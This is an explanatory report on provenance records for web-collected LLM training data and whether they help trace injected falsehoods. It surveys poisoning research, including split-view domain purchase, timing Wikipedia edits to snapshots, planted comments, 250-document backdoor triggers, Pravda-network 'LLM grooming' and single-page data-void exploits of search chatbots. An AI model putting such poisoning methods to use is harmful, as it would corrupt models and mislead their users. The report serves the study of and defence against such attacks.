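# Provenance obligations for AI developers that collect web training data

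## How web pages become training data, and what provenance means

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from text that other people put on the web. A developer collects billions of pages, extracts their text, discards most of the pages and trains a model to predict the words in the rest. Anyone can publish on the web, so some of that text is wrong, sometimes deliberately. An injected falsehood is a false claim that someone places on the web, or in a dataset, so that a model will learn and repeat it. Planting one is a form of data poisoning, which means altering training data to change a model's behaviour.

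Laws in the European Union and California now require some developers to describe where their training data came from. This information is called provenance, a record of where a piece of data came from, who made or collected it, when, and how it was changed. Lawmakers wanted it mainly for copyright, privacy and general openness. Whether it also helps against injected falsehoods depends on how web pages are collected and processed before a model is trained on them.

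In a hypothetical case, a local newspaper publishes an article about a dam, and a reader comments below it that the dam failed its last safety inspection. The reader knows this claim is false.

### Crawling and storage

A crawler is a program that fetches web pages and follows their links to find more. Some developers run their own, but much of the web text in training data comes from Common Crawl, a California non-profit with a handful of employees. It has crawled the web since 2008 and gives the results away, according to the Mozilla Foundation (2024). It releases a dated snapshot about once a month. The October 2026 snapshot holds 2.16 billion pages. The August crawl ran from 7 to 20 August and reached 33.1 million registered domains, according to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026).

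This is still a small sample of the web, and a single snapshot contains only part of what the archive holds from any one site. Common Crawl (2026) explains that its crawler returns less and less often to pages that seldom change. The dam article might therefore appear in the March snapshot but not in April's or May's, and anyone looking for it later would have to search several snapshots.

The source record is most complete at this point. *Navigating the WARC file format* (Merity, 2014) describes three kinds of file that Common Crawl stores. The main file, in WARC (Web ARChive) format, contains the raw page with its address, the time of capture to the second, the server's network address and a hash (a short string computed from the content, which changes if the content does). The second lists computed details such as the page's links. The third contains the page's plain text, still preceded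 by its address and capture date.

All this establishes that a certain server sent certain content at a certain moment. It shows who wrote the words, and when, only if the page itself includes that information. This is a serious gap for the dam comment, because the address belongs to the newspaper rather than the commenter. Pages with comments are common enough for this to matter. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and detected comments on 3.4% of them in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*.

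If the newspaper deletes the comment in June, the copy Common Crawl captured in March still contains it. Common Crawl follows robots.txt, the file in which a site's owner tells crawlers which pages to avoid, and accepts removal requests, but it cannot edit its archive files after publishing them.

### From page to plain text

A web page is mostly code, menus, advertisements and other material that a developer does not want a model to learn, so extraction software removes it. In the pipeline that *ReScraper* (2026) describes, extraction removed 58% of the tokens, the units of text that a language model reads, often words or parts of words. A model then edited or rewrote some of the remaining pages, so their text no longer matched what the sites had published.

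The archive's hash covers the original page, so it cannot confirm that the extracted text is intact. A developer who wants that assurance has to compute a new hash for the extracted text and keep a record linking the two versions.

Extractors often keep the comments on a page. Graf and colleagues planted simulated comments in archived pages and ran Resiliparse, a widely used extractor, on them. 71.9% of the comments remained in the extracted text. The claim about the dam is now probably in the same block of text as the article, under the newspaper's web address.

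Developers choose their extractors for speed and yield, and rarely consider provenance. Freeburg (2026), in *The Announcement Carries the Cue*, traced the choices behind the best-known public text collections. DCLM's developers picked Resiliparse because it ran eight times faster than an alternative of equal quality. C4's developers, working earlier, kept only lines that ended in a full stop or similar mark, which discarded every heading and presumably many bylines and dates. According to Freeburg, no dataset card (a structured description that accompanies a dataset) records how a document was processed before it was included. If so, the part of provenance that covers changes to a document is lost early, even where the document's address survives.

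### Filtering, deduplication and mixing

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives the clearest public account of the next steps. The developers began with 104 Common Crawl snapshots containing 252.6 billion documents. They removed addresses on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, then filtered out documents that were too short or too long, full of symbols, repetitive, or not in English, which left 38.8 billion documents.

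The blocklist is the only one of these filters that uses provenance. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), which covers a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, describes similar blocking of known malicious domains. A blocklist excludes sites with a bad reputation, so it lets through a comment under a respectable newspaper's article. The other filters measure form and quality, so false text can score as well as true text if it is equally well written.

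Deduplication comes next and removes almost as much. The Olmo 3 team found that 67% of the remaining documents were exact copies of others. Near-copies made up 23% of what was left after that. A third pass removed long repeated passages within documents, and the pool ended at 9.7 billion documents. *CuraWeb* (2026), which draws on twelve years of snapshots, reports a similarly large reduction from removing exact copies alone, from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion.

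Developers remove near-identical pages because repeated text wastes training effort, but doing so also destroys evidence. The Olmo 3 team kept only the page with the latest crawl date from each group of near-identical pages. Suppose forty obscure websites had copied out the claim about the dam in the same week. An investigator would want the earliest copy, which is likely to be closest to the origin, and a list of all forty sites, because that pattern suggests a campaign. The one remaining page would provide neither. Developers can keep a record of this history by logging the addresses and dates of the copies before deleting them.

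The developer then mixes the web text with other material and decides how much of each kind to use. The Olmo 3 team sorted its web documents into 24 topics and 20 quality grades, and used some of the best documents several times. The final mix contained 5.93 trillion tokens. Academic PDFs supplied 13.6% of it, computer code 6.89%, and Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks together 0.04%.

Some of these parts are copied from earlier collections. Olmo 3's scientific papers from the arXiv repository came from Proof-Pile-2, which had taken them from RedPajama. This chain is public, so a reader can follow it. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken*, found that such "datasets-of-datasets" often neglect or lose the original provenance information because there is no standard structure for it. A reader can then trace the data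 only to the collection it was last copied from.

### Training

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The developer joins the documents into one long stream, with a marker between them, and cuts the stream into pieces of fixed length. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained on pieces of 4,097 tokens each. One piece might start halfway through the dam article and finish in a recipe from another site.

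Developers normally leave the address out of this stream, though the dataset's files may still include it. FineWeb-Edu, a public dataset used in *Beyond URLs* (2025), gives the full address of every document. A developer can also choose to train on the address. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) put the address, country and continent in front of each news article during pretraining. They tested the models on questions whose right answer differs between two countries. Their larger model shifted towards the right answer for both countries in 24.13% of cases, compared with 21.36% for a model trained on the same articles without the labels. This shows that a source label can affect what a model learns, but the gain is modest and concerns geography, so it is not evidence that a model can learn which sources lie.

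A developer can also record exactly which text a model was trained on at each step. Donaghy and colleagues determined the order of their training data using only a starting number and the list of data files, so an outsider can rebuild the text behind any single training step and rerun that step on ordinary hardware. Few developers do this. Even Olmo 3's published training mixes are reconstructions of what the developers sampled during the runs, though they include every document that contributed at least one token.

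After pretraining, the text remains in the model only as small adjustments to its weights, which are billions of numbers. *Tracing the Data Trail*, a survey of the field by Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), points out that these weights do not link back to the training data. If the finished model's answer includes the fact that the dam failed its inspection, nothing in the answer shows that this came from the newspaper.

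Later training adds smaller amounts of more carefully selected material, such as solved problems and example conversations. Other models write a growing share of this material, which Hohensinner and colleagues warn adds a second layer of unknown sources. A model that has learned the claim about the dam might repeat it in practice questions for a newer model, and the best available source record for those questions would name the older model.

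### Three levels of provenance

Developers can keep or publish provenance at three levels of detail. A dataset-level record names the dataset, for example "Common Crawl, snapshots to December 2024". A website-level record lists the domains that supplied the text, and perhaps how much came from each. A document-level record, or source record, gives the address, capture date and hash of one page.

In the dam example, the dataset entry is almost useless because it fits billions of documents equally well. A list of websites would include the newspaper, along with millions of other sites. Only a source record leads to the archived page, where a person can read the comment and see that the newspaper's staff did not write it. Even then, the commenter's identity may remain unknown.

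Keeping source records is also different from publishing them, since a developer could hold a perfect record for every document and publish none. In their survey, Hohensinner and colleagues reserve "transparency" for how far people can observe a model and its data, and "traceability" for the ability to connect a model's output to the underlying data.

### Origin and truth

Whether a developer may use a text depends on its licence. Longpre and colleagues report that developers frequently use datasets for the later stages of training in ways the licences do not permit, and even an exact record of a dataset's origin would not make such use lawful.

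A text is authentic if it comes from its apparent author and nobody has altered it since. This is separate from whether its source was recorded accurately. For example, an archive can record the correct address of a page that impersonates a government agency.

A statement can be authentic and have a known origin but still be false. Common Crawl says in its terms of use that it cannot guarantee the "truthfulness, authenticity, quality, lawfulness or accuracy" of what it collects. Every entry in the source record for the dam article can be correct even though the article is wrong about the inspection, which the dam passed. Provenance gives readers grounds for trusting or doubting a statement. A medical claim from a site that appeared last week deserves more checking than one from a long-established journal, though the journal may also be wrong.

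### Who wants provenance

Copyright holders want to know whether a developer used their work. Longpre and colleagues summarize the aims of copyright holders as compensation, control and credit, and note that an infringement claim depends on showing access to the work. European privacy law includes a right for people to have their personal information erased. According to Hohensinner and colleagues, no general method yet exists for erasing such information from a trained model, so it is more important to find it before training.

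Researchers want to repeat one another's results, explain a model's biases, and know what is in the datasets they share. LAION-5B, a widely used collection of images and captions, went offline after reports that it contained thousands of images of child sexual abuse.

Security agencies worry about a different problem, tampering. Donaghy and colleagues give the technical reason: if nobody can check that a model was trained on the data its developer declared, it could have been trained on undisclosed data or contain a backdoor. A backdoor is a behaviour that a model learns from poisoned data and that appears only when a particular trigger is present.

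These groups need different records. A list of websites may be enough for a publisher, while someone investigating a planted claim needs the document, its date, its copies and its edits. A rule written for publishers can therefore work as intended and still provide very little of what the investigator needs.

### Catching and tracing

Against injected falsehoods, a provenance measure can be useful at two moments, and each supplies a test.

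A measure passes the catch test if it could lead a developer to find and remove the falsehood before training. For that to happen, the developer has to have the information while still filtering the data, the information has to distinguish the false document from ordinary ones, and someone has to check it. A record first compiled after training therefore fails the test for that model.

The trace test is whether, once a model has repeated the falsehood, someone could trace its answer back to the documents behind it. The investigator needs access to source records that have survived deduplication and mixing. Because the model's weights keep no link to the data, the investigator also needs a way to connect the answer to particular documents. Methods that estimate this connection are called data attribution.

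The comment about the dam would probably get past the catch test, since its address and date look normal. Tracing it is more likely to work. If the developer has kept the training text and its source records, searching for the dam's name might find the page within minutes, but a person would still have to open the archived copy and notice that the claim came from a comment.

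## How false content on the web reaches a model

The claim about the dam could reach a chatbot's users by two routes. A model might learn the claim when a developer trains it on the newspaper's page. Or the chatbot might search the web when someone asks about the dam, find the page and use its text in the answer. Many chatbots now search the web, and a user may not be able to tell whether a claim came from training or from a search.

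Rules on training data cover false content that a model learns in training, but not content that a chatbot fetches to answer a question. A fetched page need not be in any training set, so even a perfect record of the training data could omit it. Researchers have studied the training route mainly by planting text in experiments. Most of the evidence on real propaganda campaigns comes from putting questions to chatbots that search the web.

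### Getting text into a training set

Researchers studying data poisoning used to assume that an attacker could already alter the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could do so, and found two weaknesses in how people shared datasets at the time.

Image collections such as LAION-400M were lists of web addresses with captions. Each developer downloaded the images separately, sometimes long after the list was compiled. The content at an address can change in the meantime, for example when the owner lets the domain name lapse and a stranger registers it. Carlini and colleagues called this split-view poisoning, because the compiler and the later user see different content at the same address. They estimated that controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M would have cost $60. Across ten datasets, a buyer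 with $1,000 could have controlled at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset.

The other weakness concerned Wikipedia. Its volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots, whose timing was predictable. An edit that is live during a snapshot stays in that copy even if a moderator soon removes it from the website. Carlini and colleagues used the term "frontrunning" for timing a malicious edit so that a snapshot captures it.

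Both attacks are now partly obsolete. Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone was using the first, and they warned the maintainers of all ten datasets. Six adopted hashes so that downloaders could spot a changed file. Common Crawl was always less exposed to split-view poisoning because it stores the page itself. But, like Wikipedia, it keeps deleted text in old snapshots.

Graf and colleagues studied a more ordinary way in, the comment section. They estimated the chance that a planted comment ends up in a training set by multiplying three numbers:

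0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The 0.034 is the share of Common Crawl pages with comments, 0.719 is the share of planted comments that remain after text extraction, and 0.055 is the share that then gets through filtering. The last figure is the product of three pass rates. The rules on length, symbols and repetition kept 28.8% of the pages, the language filter kept 40.4% of those, and the quality filter kept 47.1% of what remained.

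The 0.13% applies to a page picked at random from the crawl, and most such pages have no comments. The dam comment is already on a page that Common Crawl has captured, so only the last two numbers apply to it, and its chance of inclusion is about 4%. Even 0.13% of Common Crawl is a lot of text. By comparison, Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in the collection behind Olmo 3, the open model whose filtering steps Graf and colleagues copied.

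The estimate has several weak points, most of which Graf and colleagues acknowledge. They did not post comments on real websites, which may block automated posting in ways an archived page does not show. In a larger count, fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments accepted them from people without an account. The filters all came from one developer, and the big companies may crawl and filter differently. Adverts also turned out not to be a route for false content. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in archived pages and found no advertising text, because adverts load only when a browser runs the page's code.

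Graf and colleagues also tested how often different kinds of poisoned text survive when a developer has a model rewrite web pages before training. Passages of random characters survived in 1.2% of documents, the trigger phrase of a backdoor in 6.7%, and a plain claim that one company was better than another in 65.3%. Rewriting therefore removes most of the strange-looking text that backdoors depend on, but leaves most false claims written in ordinary prose. It also changes the wording of those claims, which would make them harder to find later by searching for the original sentence.

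### How much text it takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the training data to poison a model, as researchers had assumed until recently. Under that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text. The experiment was the largest of its kind at the time.

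Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and were trained on between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. They aimed to create a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

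To measure the attack's effect, the researchers compared the model's writing with and without the trigger, using perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016% of the set for the largest. The largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but were no less vulnerable.

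Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, and when they poisoned the later stage of training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. In each case, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

The experiment tested a backdoor that produces gibberish, so it does not show that 250 web pages could make a model believe a lie, although people often cite it as if it did. A backdoor's trigger is usually a phrase that appears nowhere else, so no other document trains the model to respond to it differently. A false claim about a well-known subject has to compete with everything true that people have written about it. False claims are probably easier to teach when hardly anyone writes about the subject, such as the last inspection of one dam, because the model might see only a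 few pages about it.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. When they continued training on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened. Their largest training set was also small by current standards (Olmo 3's final mix is more than twenty times the size), so applying the result to today's models means extrapolating.

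Graf and colleagues came closer to testing beliefs. They wrote short passages that favoured Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna, and mixed them into the training data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Then they gave each model new pairs of sentences, identical except that the company names were swapped, and recorded how often it assigned the higher probability to the sentence that favoured the same company as the passages. A model with no preference would score about 50%.

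They tested each model twice, once after pretraining and once after instruction tuning, a later stage in which the model learns from example conversations. The instruction tuning contained no poisoned text. The largest model gave these results:

| Share of training tokens poisoned | Score after pretraining | Score after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% (+11.2 points) | 53.6% (+2.3) |
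| 0.01% | 71.2% (+18.7) | 54.6% (+3.3) |
| 0.1% | 71.5% (+19.0) | 54.0% (+2.6) |

The smallest dose had a clear effect on the pretrained model, but instruction tuning removed most of it. With only twenty test questions for each pair of companies, the two or three points that remained may be noise. These passages were written as labelled conversations between a user and an assistant. When Graf and colleagues removed the labels, so that the text looked more like an ordinary comment, the highest dose still moved the pretrained model by 18.2 points, but the effect disappeared after instruction tuning.

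Instruction tuning also removed more of the effect from larger models. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of it, while the two largest kept less than 15%. If that trend continues, commercial models would be harder to influence in this way. But the effect was a preference between car makers. Instruction tuning may teach a model to be even-handed about brands without removing a specific false claim that never comes up in the example conversations. Alber and colleagues, who planted medical misinformation in training data, are among the few to have tested false statements directly.

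Even the smallest dose was far larger than a single false comment about a dam. The largest model trained on roughly 52 billion tokens, so 0.001% is about 520,000 tokens, or some ten thousand comments of the length that Graf and colleagues planted. The passages were also added directly to the training data, so they did not have to get past a developer's filters.

### Propaganda in the training data

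The best-known real campaign is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. It has about 150 sites and publishes nothing original, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). It republishes content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in many languages. Estimates of its size depend on the counting method. In *Link by link*, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, counts 87 sites and more than 5.8 million articles.

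In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be targeting chatbots rather than human readers. The group called this "LLM grooming". The evidence of intent is mostly circumstantial. The clearest statement comes from John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based in Moscow, who told a conference of Russian officials that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

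The network's pages have entered the raw material for training. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council think tank, searched Common Crawl for the network's English-language site. It found 37 articles in the entire archive in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later, according to its report *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026). The network's content can also enter indirectly, through Wikipedia. In *“Pravda” Network*, CheckFirst, a Finnish company that tracks influence campaigns, counts more than 1,900 links to the network in 44 language versions of the encyclopedia.

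A model may not have learned from a page that is in Common Crawl, because developers filter what they take. At least one developer has removed the Pravda network by name, as *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes. To test whether Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had learned from an article, DFRLab gave it the opening sentence and checked whether it would write the rest. This test could not work for most Pravda articles, because the network published them after the model's training data ended in December 2023.

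DFRLab therefore tried older propaganda, starting with a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had captured the article at least 17 times that year, and the model reproduced it almost word for word. DFRLab then tried a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation. The archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages, but the model could not reproduce any that DFRLab tested. Common Crawl had captured most pages from Glassbridge, a pro-Chinese network, without their text, because its crawler does not run the code that displays it.

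DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised" and that the Pravda pages will almost certainly skew future models. The first claim is fair if it means that the data contains propaganda, but the second goes beyond the evidence. A model that can complete an RT article has memorized the text, but its answers to users might still contradict the article's claims. DFRLab also cites the 250-document result to show how easily a model's answers can be compromised, although that experiment produced only gibberish.

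Stronger evidence on training comes from China. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, collected more than 700,000 news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset made largely from Common Crawl, for long overlaps with those articles. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share with matches ranged from about 3% to 24%.

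Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news domain. The rest were on other websites that had copied the text or shared a source with it. Even a complete and accurate list of the websites in the dataset would therefore miss most of this material, as would a blocklist of state media.

Waight and colleagues then tested whether such text changes a model. They took Llama 2, an older Meta model trained on little Chinese text, and trained it further on articles scripted by the state. After 6,400 articles, its answers were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's in almost 80% of cases. Training on other Chinese text had a similar but weaker effect. Commercial models could also complete between 3% and almost 10% of the distinctive phrases from state-coordinated articles, which suggests that their training data included this material.

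Finally, Waight and colleagues compared 37 countries that each have a language spoken mostly within their borders. Where the media were less free, models answering in the country's language were more favourable to its government. This is a correlation, and Waight and colleagues say that no single part of their evidence is decisive. They also think the influence on models has so far been unintentional. Their tests measured how favourable an answer was to a government, not whether it was false. Even so, this is the best evidence that an organized publishing campaign can affect models through their training data, though the campaign was the work of a state that controlled its country's press for many years.

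### The dispute over chatbots' answers

Most publicity about the Pravda network concerns what chatbots tell their users. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, questioned ten leading chatbots about false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the stories in 33% of their answers (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*). Sadeghi and Blachez attributed this to the 3.6 million articles the network published in 2024.

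Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disagreed. They objected that NewsGuard had not published its full set of questions or its scoring rules, had chosen obscure questions, and had not separated answers that repeated a false claim from answers that called it disinformation.

In one study, researchers put 13 questions to each of four chatbots, four times in Britain and four times in Switzerland, which gave 416 answers. Only 5% supported the false claim. The chatbots cited the Pravda network in 8% of answers, usually while casting doubt on its claim. But of the 30 answers that cited the network without endorsing its claim, about a third presented its pages as one side of "conflicting reports", and only one identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation.

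Almost all the citations came in answers to narrow questions about details that mainstream news had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that the cause was "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A chatbot that searches for such a subject finds whatever has been published. They argued that if grooming had worked, the network's pages should have turned up in answers to all kinds of questions.

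The low figures that Alyukov and colleagues report are a useful correction, though the study is small and all the answers come from a single day in April 2025. Their argument about the cause is less convincing. Data voids explain why the network's pages appear in chatbots' answers, but they do not rule out that someone put the pages there on purpose. An operation that wanted to influence chatbots would do well to publish on subjects that nobody else covers, which would produce the same result. Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone can create a void artificially, and Lawfare, a website on law and national security, treats data voids and deliberate grooming as separate problems that both exist.

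Neither side's test shows what the models learned in training. The chatbots could search the web, so when an answer links to a Pravda page, the chatbot most likely found the page while answering. NewsGuard's own account also supports this explanation. In its later audit of false claims in the news generally, the share of answers that repeated them rose from 18% to 35% in a year. The Ukrainian site Mezha reported that Sadeghi attributed the increase to live search, because chatbots that had previously declined to answer some questions were now looking them up. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the figure at just over 28% for eleven chatbots in January 2026.

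### Falsehoods found by live search

In July 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard tested six popular chatbots on 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. They asked two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed it was true. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the chatbots corrected the falsehood about three quarters of the time. They left falsehoods entirely unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse, and Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to correct the false story most of the time.

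Three months later, the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a non-profit that assesses disinformation risk on news sites, reported almost the opposite in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). In its tests, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large both repeated contested or false Russian claims in about 70% of their answers. When GDI asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Mistral answered yes, though GDI says this had not happened. When GDI repeated the question eight times, the answers ranged from stating the claim as fact to saying there was no evidence for it.

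Much of the gap comes from the choice of questions. NPR used stories that had spread widely on websites and social media and that NewsGuard had already checked. GDI chose subjects that pro-Kremlin sites promote and mainstream news ignores. It also counted an answer as repeating a claim even if the answer went on to question it. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48% of the answers that repeated it, and Claude in 28%. Those are roughly a third of all Mistral's answers and a fifth of Claude's, which is much closer to the other audits' results.

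The British think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a Russian organization under EU sanctions. About one answer in six supported the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their source, and 52% rebutted them, according to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026). The answers that don't mention the source are the most difficult for someone trying to trace a falsehood, because the reader has no sign that there is anything to trace.

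A single web page can be enough to exploit a data void, a subject with little reliable coverage. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) published one page on each of 56 such subjects, then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The planted page appeared in 31% of the responses, and only about a quarter of the answers that drew on it included a warning. Asking in a sceptical tone made little difference. They did not study training, so the result applies only to live search, and only to people who ask about the obscure subject by name.

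One page in a live search can thus have an effect that would probably take thousands of passages in a training set, and it is also easier to trace. In Guerra and colleagues' experiment, more than nine in ten of the responses in which the planted page appeared both gave its content and linked to it, so a reader could have opened the source. But GDI found that Claude searched in two ways, one of which produced no citations.

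Blocking a bad source from live search is easier than removing it from a trained model, but a chatbot can still find the same claim if it appears on other websites. Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting the Pravda sites in March 2025 and then began citing the network's posts on VK, a Russian social network, according to the technology site The Decoder. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for only one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed (10 against 13), though GDI notes that the sample is too small to be conclusive.

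The two routes can also affect each other. NPR reports that Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others found that models answered questions about false stories much better when their training data included fact-checks of those stories. A page can also reach a model by both routes. A chatbot may find the dam comment in a search today, and a developer may train on an archived copy of the page next year, even if the newspaper has deleted the comment by then.

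## What the EU's public summary of training content requires

A trained model keeps no link to its training data, so outsiders depend on what the developer publishes about that data. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024 and has required developers to publish a summary of their training data since August 2025.

Article 53(1)(d) of the Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train each model. A provider is the company or body that places a model on the EU market, and a general-purpose AI model is one that can perform a wide range of tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Providers must write the summary using a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

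According to Recital 107 in the Act's preamble, the summary should help people with "legitimate interests", including copyright holders, to enforce their rights under EU law. It should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed" and respect trade secrets. For example, a provider might name its main data collections and describe its other sources in prose.

The AI Office held a consultation in 2024, presented a draft in January 2025 and received comments from 111 companies, associations and other bodies. The European Commission published the final version, *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), on 24 July 2025. The notice lists who should benefit: copyright holders, people whose personal data ended up in training sets, companies that build products on a model, researchers, and users worried about being locked in to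 one company. It does not mention planted falsehoods or data poisoning, though it expresses the hope that researchers can assess risks and harms linked to the data.

The summary must cover every stage of training, from pretraining to the final adjustments. It does not have to cover what a chatbot fetches while answering a question, unless the model is also trained on that material. The Commission accepts that fetched material can strongly affect an answer, but leaves its disclosure voluntary.

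### Size, type and date

The template begins with the names of the provider and the model, any earlier model it was built on, and the date the model went on the EU market. The provider then lists the modalities in the training data, such as text, images, audio and video, and ticks a size band for each.

For text, the bands are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. The middle band includes both the smallest training set in Souly and colleagues' poisoning experiment, at 6 billion tokens, and Olmo 3's final mix, which is almost a thousand times as large at 5.93 trillion. The image bands divide at 1 million and 1 billion images, and the audio and video bands at 10,000 and 1 million hours.

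Providers also describe the types of content, such as press articles or social media comments, and the languages. They give the month they last collected data and state whether the model keeps learning from newer data. For someone investigating a planted claim, that month may be the most useful entry on the form, because it can rule out the training data as the source. If the data ends in December 2023 and the claim first appeared in 2024, the model must have got it from somewhere else.

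### Public datasets

Under the template, a public dataset is one that someone other than the provider compiled and that anyone can download for free. The provider must name and link to each "large" public dataset, meaning one that makes up more than 3% of all the public data of the same modality that the provider used, measured after filtering. For other public datasets, a general description of the content is enough.

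A provider has to name a dataset only if it exceeds 3%, so it never has to name more than 33 for any one modality. Well-known sources can easily fall below this threshold. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together supplied 0.04% of Olmo 3's final mix, so a provider with the same mix would not have to name Wikipedia, even though Carlini and colleagues had shown how an attacker could time false edits so that they enter its snapshots.

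The most important detail in the template is that Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, because so much web text comes from it. A provider that uses Common Crawl has to name the archive and explain in general terms how it chose parts of it, but does not have to list any of its websites. A provider that crawls the same websites itself has to list some of them, so two providers could train models on the same newspaper page and only one would have to name the newspaper.

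The Commission's template forbids providers from splitting a dataset to get under the threshold. A provider that started from 104 Common Crawl snapshots, as Olmo 3's developers did, could otherwise treat each snapshot as a separate dataset and name none of them, since each is less than 1% of the total on average. The template does not require providers to check whether a dataset contains earlier ones. If a collection contains papers copied from an older collection, the provider names only the collection it downloaded.

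### Scraped websites

If a provider collected web pages itself, or had someone collect them for it, it must name the crawlers and explain what they were for and how they behaved, including whether they obeyed robots.txt and paywalls. It must also give the first and last months of collection and describe the kinds of website scraped, such as news sites, blogs and forums. Finally, it must list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content scraped. Small and medium-sized firms must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

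For a large web crawl, a large provider's list would be much longer than a small firm's. Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl reached 33.1 million registered domains. A large provider that used pages from that many domains in its own crawl would have to list 3.3 million of them. A small firm would have to list 1,000, or 0.003%, because its list is capped at that number for any crawl of more than 20,000 domains.

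The list gives domain names in the form "example.com" and does not identify individual pages or sections of a site. Blogs that share a hosting company's domain would all appear as that one domain. The provider does not have to publish how much text each domain supplied.

Providers also have some freedom in how they rank the domains. The template calls for a list that is representative "across all modalities where applicable", which could mean a separate top 10% for each of text, images and video or a single combined list. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that the Commission was preparing further guidance on this. The European Commission's *General FAQ* only repeats the 10% rule. The law firm WilmerHale points out in *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* that it is also unclear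 whether providers should measure size in bytes, tokens or something else. The choice could determine whether a site appears. An hour of video takes up more storage than thousands of news articles, so in a combined list sorted by bytes, a newspaper could rank below sites that hosted a few videos.

### Licensed, private, user and synthetic data

The template requires much less detail about data that was never on the open web. A provider that has bought licences from copyright holders must say so and tick the types of data covered, but it does not have to name the publishers or describe the material. Providers must name private datasets from other suppliers only if their use is already publicly known. Otherwise, they must give a general description.

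Providers must also state whether they trained on people's conversations with their AI models or on data from their other services, and describe those services. The last category covers all other data, including digitised books and examples written by hired workers.

The entry for synthetic data, text or other material that an AI model generated for training, is more informative. The provider must name any model on the market that produced such data and link to that model's summary. If an older model passed on the claim about the dam through synthetic data, a reader could at least follow the link from the newer model's summary to the older one's.

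The synthetic data category excludes the use of AI to "clean or enrich" data. The template does not settle whether a web page that a model has rewritten before training counts as cleaned or synthetic data.

### Filtering

In the last part of the template, providers must describe how they respected websites that had used their right under copyright law to opt out of text and data mining. They must also describe in general terms how they avoided or removed illegal content. The Commission's examples of illegal content are child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and the unauthorized use of protected works.

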